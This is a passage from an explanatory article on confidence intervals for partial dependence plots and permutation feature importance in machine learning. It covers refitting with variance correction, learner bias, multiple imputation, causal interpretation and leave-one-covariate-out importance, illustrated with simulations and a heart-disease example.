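A second simulation compared refitting with the model-based bands of Moosbauer and colleagues. The data followed $Y = 4X_1 - 2X_2 + 2X_3 - X_4 + X_5 + \varepsilon$, again with independent uniform features, but the noise had only a fifth of the signal's standard deviation. Molnar and colleagues ran 1,000 repetitions with a linear model and a Gaussian process, and this time measured coverage against the DGP-PD.

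For the linear model with 200 rows, the model-based bands covered the truth 34% of the time, compared with 95% for corrected bands from 15 subsampled refits. With 1,000 rows, the figures were 35% and 95%. For the Gaussian process, the model-based bands covered the truth 66% of the time with 200 rows and 71% with 1,000, while the corrected bands covered it at least 95% of the time.

The model-based bands are too narrow because they leave out Monte Carlo error. With 200 rows, this error had a standard deviation of 0.15, while the linear model's band extended only about 0.075 to either side of the curve. This error matters less than the 34% coverage suggests, at least to a scientist interested in the curve's shape. In a linear model each feature adds its own term, so different test rows move the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. This is an inference from the set-up, but it agrees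 with a result by Heiß and colleagues that centring a curve removes its Monte Carlo variance when the feature has no interactions in the model.

The low noise also explains why the corrected bands reached 95% here but only about 80% for the linear model in the first simulation. With little noise, the coefficients hardly vary, so most of the variation comes from the test rows. Nadeau and Bengio derived their value of $c$ for this situation. The 95% is therefore a favourable case, and a scientist with noisy data should expect a result closer to that of the first simulation.

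### How many refits, and how large a training set

Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits and consider 10 to 20 acceptable. When they varied the number from 2 to 30, the intervals were wide and the averages unstable below about 10 refits, and the intervals hardly narrowed any further above about 20. Coverage got worse as the number grew, even with the correction, because the term $1/m$ in the formula partly makes up for a $c$ that is too small, and this term shrinks with every additional refit. They suggest the bootstrap for more cautious intervals. Analysts who use it and also tune the learner by resampling need to be careful, because copies of one row can end up in both the training and the validation data.

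Later papers give different advice. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, compared 13 methods on 19 prediction problems. For all but small datasets, they recommend the Nadeau-Bengio correction with at least 25 subsamples, each using 90% of the rows for training. With about 100 rows, they prefer methods that need more computation, one of which requires at least 625 model fits. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), who present the R package *xplainfi* for feature importance, cite both the earlier and the later advice and describe the coverage of the corrected intervals as improved but still imperfect. Their package warns users who run fewer than 10 refits.

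The two recommendations concern different quantities. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues studied prediction error, and they had reason to favour large training sets because a learner trained on 63.2% of the rows is usually somewhat worse than one trained on all of them, so the interval is centred on the wrong value. This also applies to PD and PFI, whose averages can change with training set size.

A 90% share, however, makes the training sets overlap more, while $c$ falls from 0.58 to 0.11. For PD, the rough calculation that reproduced the linear simulation gives coverage of only about 0.4 with 25 subsamples and this share, compared with 0.80 for the original settings. The newer settings are not advisable for PD bands until someone has tested them for that purpose. They are more plausible for PFI, which is a difference between losses on test rows.

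Even for prediction error, the evidence on the correction is mixed. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found excellent average coverage with the 90% share, after excluding three problems on which every method did poorly. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 benchmark datasets, found that corrected 95% intervals from cross-validation had only about 76% coverage.

### The heart-disease example again

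Refitting the model can strengthen a conclusion as well as weaken it. In the 2021 version of the paper, which used data on 1,599 wines, a single random forest gave alcohol and sulphates almost the same importance for predicting quality. When importance was averaged over 15 forests, alcohol was clearly more important, and the two intervals did not overlap.

The heart-disease researcher, who had trained her single forest on 60% of the records, now refits it 15 times on resampled training sets and applies the correction. Only two features have importance intervals that exclude zero: the slope of the ST segment in the electrocardiogram and the type of chest pain. The model-level intervals also exclude zero for only these two. Sex and the drop in the ST segment during exercise rank next in the average over forests, while cholesterol, which had looked important in the single forest, drops in the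 ranking.

When she averages over the forests, the curve for age still rises, with a marked increase around 55, so that part of her reading still holds. The bump flattens, which suggests that at least part of it came from one particular fit. The band is wider than the one for the single forest.

Her intervals are probably still somewhat too narrow. In the simulations, corrected PFI intervals for forests had coverage between 0.86 and 0.94, even though the features were independent and drawing replacement values was easy. Her intervals also leave out the uncertainty from her conditional sampler, because she trains it only once. Wider intervals would not restore any of the features she has dropped, but they could cast doubt on the two that remain.

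## What a scientist may conclude

Even with a confidence interval that has perfect coverage, the heart-disease researcher could draw conclusions only about her learner's average curve or score. To report a finding about heart disease, she also needs a learner whose average is close to the truth, a measure that fits her question and an interval that accounts for every important source of error. Advising patients on what to change also requires causal assumptions.

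### A learner with little bias

Molnar and colleagues call the assumption of an unbiased learner critical and say that it is difficult to test. A biased learner can make similar errors in every refit. The results then vary little between refits, so the interval is narrow and the error can't be detected from the output.

Heiß and colleagues measured this error in simulations, where they knew the true curves. They used three data-generating processes and two learners, XGBoost and a generalised additive model (GAM). XGBoost builds a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The GAM in this study adds up smooth curves for single features and smooth surfaces for pairs of features. The researchers ran each learner with tuned settings and with settings chosen to overfit, on 1,250 and 10,000 rows, and repeated every combination 30 times.

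In one process, the true function is $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The true marginal curve for $x_1$ is a straight line with slope 1, because $x_2$ averages zero and its square only adds a constant. The table shows how closely the tuned learners matched this line when Heiß and colleagues computed the curve on held-out rows. The standard deviations and the bias of the GAM with 1,250 rows follow from their published errors and variances.

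| Learner | Rows | Typical bias | Standard deviation between repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 1,250 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| GAM | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| XGBoost | 1,250 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| XGBoost | 10,000 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The true line's height has a standard deviation of about 1 over the plotted range, so a bias of 0.54 is large. With 1,250 rows, an interval of two standard deviations extends only 0.22 to either side of the XGBoost curve, and over much of the range it would miss the true line. More data makes this worse, because with eight times as many rows the interval narrows by about 40% but the bias falls by only about 20%.

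Extrapolation is the likely cause, since trees cannot continue a trend into regions without data. The GAM has the right form for this function and continues it correctly. Heiß and colleagues also tested accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which add up small changes in the prediction and use only rows near each value of the feature. XGBoost's bias relative to the true ALE curve was 0.15 with 1,250 rows and 0.05 with 10,000.

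A scientist with real data cannot calculate these biases, but she can fit two very different learners and compare their curves. Here the curves from the GAM and XGBoost would have differed visibly. Similar curves are weaker evidence, since two learners can share a bias.

Heiß and colleagues also examined which rows to use for the plot. Computing the curve on the training rows can add an estimation bias to the learner bias, learner variance and Monte Carlo error, but they found this bias negligible, even for overfitted models. Training and plotting on all rows usually gave a smaller error than setting a fifth of them aside. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the curves of five models that each leave out a different fifth, was often better still. For the overfitted XGBoost with 1,250 rows, it cut the variance of the curve for $x_2$ from 0.24 to 0.13. The study covered only low-dimensional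 data and two types of model, and its advice applies to PD but not to PFI, which still needs held-out rows.

### A measure that fits the question

A doctor might ask whether a biomarker is associated with a disease, whether it still helps to predict the disease when all other markers are known, or whether a few chosen markers could replace it. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that no importance score can answer more than one of these questions.

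A large marginal PFI does not show that a feature is associated with the target, because it can be large even for a feature that is independent of the target. In the paper's counterexample, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical, the target is independent of both, and all three are standard normal. The model $x_1 - x_2$ predicts zero for every real case, which is the best possible prediction, and its mean squared error is 1. Shuffling $x_1$ makes it independent of $x_2$, so their difference has a variance of 2. The error rises to 3, and the PFI of $x_1$ is 2.

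Permutation feature importance (PFI) can be non-zero even for features that are unrelated to the target. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations with two such features, which were nearly identical to each other. A linear model with interactions explained 99.7% of the variance in the test data, but it contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. The two parts of this term cancelled in the original data but not after one feature was shuffled, so both features appeared important. A non-zero marginal PFI proves an association with the target only if the feature is independent of the other features among cases with the same target value, which is seldom realistic.

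For simple association, Ewald and colleagues suggest more direct tools, such as an independence test or a model with a single feature. The conditional PDP has a similar shortcut. Averaging the true function over all cases with a given value of the feature returns the average target for those cases:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid X_S = x\right].$$

The heart-disease researcher's conditional curve for age therefore estimates how common the disease is at each age among people like those in her dataset. She could also estimate this by fitting a smooth curve to age and disease alone, which would give ordinary standard errors and need no sampler. If the forest's curve clearly differed from this simpler one, she would have reason to suspect the forest or the sampler.

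Conditional PFI measures what a feature adds to the others, and a non-zero score is strong evidence that it adds information about the target. If the sampler is accurate, a feature that adds no such information scores zero with any model and any loss. If the researcher's two remaining intervals are sound, she can conclude that ST slope and chest pain type carry information about heart disease that her other measurements lack.

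A score of zero does not generally prove that a feature is conditionally independent of the target. The model may have missed the relationship, or learning it may not reduce the loss. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a feature that changes the spread of the target but not its mean. The best prediction under squared error is the mean, so even the true function $f$ gives this feature zero importance. Zero does imply conditional independence if the model is optimal under cross-entropy loss, which scores the whole predicted distribution. But nobody can confirm that a trained model is optimal.

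Small scores are also easy to mistake for zero. In the simulation with 10,000 observations, the target was $x_4 + x_5 + x_4x_5$ plus noise, and $x_3$ was a close copy of $x_4$. Ewald and colleagues list $x_5$ as the only feature associated with the target given all the others. But $x_4$ is associated too, because it helps determine the target and $x_3$ is not an exact copy of it. The conditional DGP-PFI of $x_4$ is 0.04, compared with about 4 for $x_5$, so it would be almost invisible on a bar chart.

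The risk of false positives also grows with the number of features tested. If 20 features are all irrelevant, exact 95% intervals will exclude zero for one of them on average. With a coverage of 0.86, the lowest figure for corrected forest intervals in the earlier simulations, the average would be nearly three. Burk and colleagues advise controlling the chance of any false positive in a confirmatory study. In exploratory work, they consider limiting the expected share of false positives among the features declared important to be often sufficient.

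### Counting all the uncertainty

The learner-level interval leaves out errors from several steps of an analysis, including training the conditional sampler. Molnar and colleagues explain that the sampler's training error is hard to separate from learner variance, because samplers trained on overlapping data are correlated with one another and possibly with the models. The interval also does not account for uncertainty in the choice of learner. The heart-disease researcher chose her forest by a small margin, and with another sample she might have chosen a different learner.

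Missing data are another source of error, and Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, added them to the framework. Wright also co-wrote the 2023 paper. Analysts often fill each gap with one plausible value and then treat it as if they had observed it, which is called single imputation. Multiple imputation creates several completed datasets with different filled-in values. The analyst computes an estimate and its variance on each one and combines them with Rubin's rules:

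$$V_{\text{total}} = \bar W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)B.$$

Here $M$ is the number of completed datasets, $\bar W$ is the average variance within them and $B$ is the variance of the estimates across them. Single imputation provides no way to estimate $B$.

Golchian and Wright based their simulations on the two processes that Molnar and colleagues had used, but with correlated features. They deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the values in datasets of 1,000 rows. In some runs they deleted values completely at random, and in others the deletions depended on observed values or on the deleted values themselves. They compared two kinds of single imputation (filling in the feature's mean, and a method based on random forests) with two kinds of multiple imputation. For each method, they refitted linear models and XGBoost on resampled data and checked how often the intervals contained the learner's average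 for complete data. They repeated each setting 1,000 times.

Single imputation gave intervals that were too narrow. Mean imputation did especially poorly for PFI, and coverage generally fell as more values went missing. In most settings, only multiple imputation gave coverage close to 95%, and its coverage was often better than that of the complete-data analysis. Golchian and Wright attribute this to offsetting errors, since multiple imputation overstated the variance and the bootstrap understated it. They warn that these errors might not cancel in practice. Results were also worse in some settings where whether a value was missing depended on the value itself.

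They then deleted 40% of the values at random from the wine dataset that Molnar and colleagues had used in 2021. The mean squared error of XGBoost was 0.41 with complete data, 0.42 with multiple imputation and 0.48 with mean imputation. Mean imputation raised the error only modestly, but it drastically understated the importance of alcohol, the top feature. It also flattened the effect of very high alcohol content, because it had replaced many extreme values with average ones. Its intervals were narrower than those from the complete data, which made the results look more certain even though 40% of the values were missing. Multiple imputation gave wider intervals and a curve close to the original, but it required 600 model fits, with 15 refits on each of 40 completed datasets.

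### From association to cause

A marginal PDP can show a causal effect under conditions that Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, set out. They noticed that Friedman's formula for the plot is the same as Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard formula for estimating causal effects from observational data:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid do(X_S = x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\left[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x, X_C]\,\right].$$

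The left side is the average target if someone intervened and set the feature to $x$ for everyone. The right side is the marginal DGP-PD, since the inner expectation is the true function $f$. The two sides are equal if the feature does not affect the other features and the other features account for every common cause of the feature and the target. Adjusting for a variable that two others both influence can create a spurious association, so adding more features is not always safer.

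The earlier illustration, $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8 between the features, shows why data alone cannot determine the effect of raising $x_1$. If $x_2$ is a common cause of $x_1$ and the target, raising $x_1$ by one unit raises the target by 2, which is the slope of the marginal curve. If $x_1$ instead causes $x_2$, raising $x_1$ by one unit also raises $x_2$ by 0.8, and the total effect is 2.8, which is the slope of the conditional curve. If an unmeasured factor influences both $x_1$ and the target, both slopes may be wrong. All three situations can produce the same data, so the scientist has to use knowledge of the subject to choose between them.

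Zhao (2024), in the lecture *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables…"*, adds the requirement of overlap, which means that every value of the feature must be possible for every combination of the other features' values. Without overlap, the marginal DGP-PD is undefined. Zhao also distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the world. A model's prediction depends only on its inputs, so an unmeasured common cause cannot distort an explanation of the model, but it can distort conclusions about patients.

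Zhao and Hastie applied the method to house prices and air pollution in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that pollution did not affect the other recorded features, such as crime and distance to the city centre, and that these features covered all common causes of pollution and prices. The curves from three learners suggested that prices hardly responded to nitric oxides below a concentration of about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, and dropped at that point. Zhao and Hastie left open whether the drop was causal or came from a common cause missing from the data.

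Molnar, Bischl and colleagues also recall a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. A hospital that treated asthma as protective and sent these patients home would have put them in danger.

Importance scores do not identify causes either. Ewald and colleagues note that symptoms are associated with a disease, but treating them does not cure it. The heart-disease researcher's two highest-scoring features, a pattern in the electrocardiogram and a type of chest pain, are signs of heart disease, so they may help a doctor diagnose it but are not targets for prevention.

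### Refitting without the feature

An analyst can remove a feature instead of replacing its values, train the learner again and measure how much the error rises. This method, called leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), needs no sampler and never evaluates a model on impossible combinations of feature values.

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, turned this idea into a population quantity that does not depend on any learner:

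$$\psi_S = V(f_0, P_0) - V(f_{0,-S}, P_0).$$

$V$ measures how well a function predicts under the true distribution $P_0$, $f_0$ is the best function of all the features, and $f_{0,-S}$ is the best function that ignores $X_S$. With squared error, $\psi_S$ equals the Total Sobol Index, which is half the conditional DGP-PFI. A scientist can therefore estimate the same quantity, up to that factor of two, by refitting or by conditional sampling.

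Conditional PFI depends on an accurate sampler, while refitting depends on two models that are both close to optimal. Williamson and colleagues therefore combine many learners into one strong ensemble, which takes a lot of computation. Refitting also requires more models. With 20 features and 15 resampled training sets, the analyst fits 315 models instead of 15. Williamson and colleagues also split the data to keep tests valid for features with zero importance, which leaves less data for training.

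Burk and colleagues show how a test can mislead when the models are not optimal. They simulated 5,000 rows from $y = 2x_1 + x_3$ plus noise, with $x_2$ correlated with $x_1$ and $x_4$ unrelated to everything. A conditional test with a random forest gave no evidence that either irrelevant feature mattered, with adjusted p-values of 0.11 and 0.40. A LOCO test with the same learner indicated that both were important, with adjusted p-values below 0.0000001. This is probably because, by default, the forest considers two random features at each split when there are four features, but only one when there are three. Removing any feature, even a useless one, therefore changes how the forest learns. The LOCO test correctly detected a difference between two fitted forests, but this difference did not come from the data-generating process.

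Recent work has tried to reduce the computation required. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) estimates the same population quantity as Williamson and colleagues, but for yes-or-no targets and with lazy training, which takes less computation than full refitting. Cheng and Zheng (2026), in *LOCO-AdaMP*, train many small models on random subsets of rows and features. To find out how well the ensemble would predict a row without a given feature, they average only the models that used neither that row nor that feature. This requires no refitting and no held-out data. Their method samples promising features more often as training proceeds, which improved predictions substantially, especially in simulations with 500 features and 200 rows. Its intervals concern a feature's importance to the trained ensemble, so a scientist would need a further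 argument to draw conclusions about the world from them.

### Three kinds of importance in one package

Burk and colleagues have built the distinction between model, learner and DGP importance into their R package *xplainfi*. The package calculates model importance from a trained model, or learner importance from an untrained learner and a resampling scheme. For learner importance, it refits the learner and can then apply the variance correction that Molnar and colleagues recommend. Of the R packages that Burk and colleagues compared, only *xplainfi* and *vimp* offer confidence intervals or tests for importance. *vimp* implements the refitting approach of Williamson and colleagues.

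There is no separate way to calculate DGP importance. Burk and colleagues advise approximating the true function with a very strong learner, for example by searching over many types of model or combining them, and then proceeding much as for learner importance. Ewald and colleagues have doubts about this strategy because the strongest learners are usually the most complex and place almost no limits on interactions between features. A model that predicts better also does not always give a curve closer to the truth. In the simulation by Heiß and colleagues with 1,250 rows, the tuned XGBoost had a bias of 0.54 for $x_1$, compared with 0.32 for the deliberately overfitted version.
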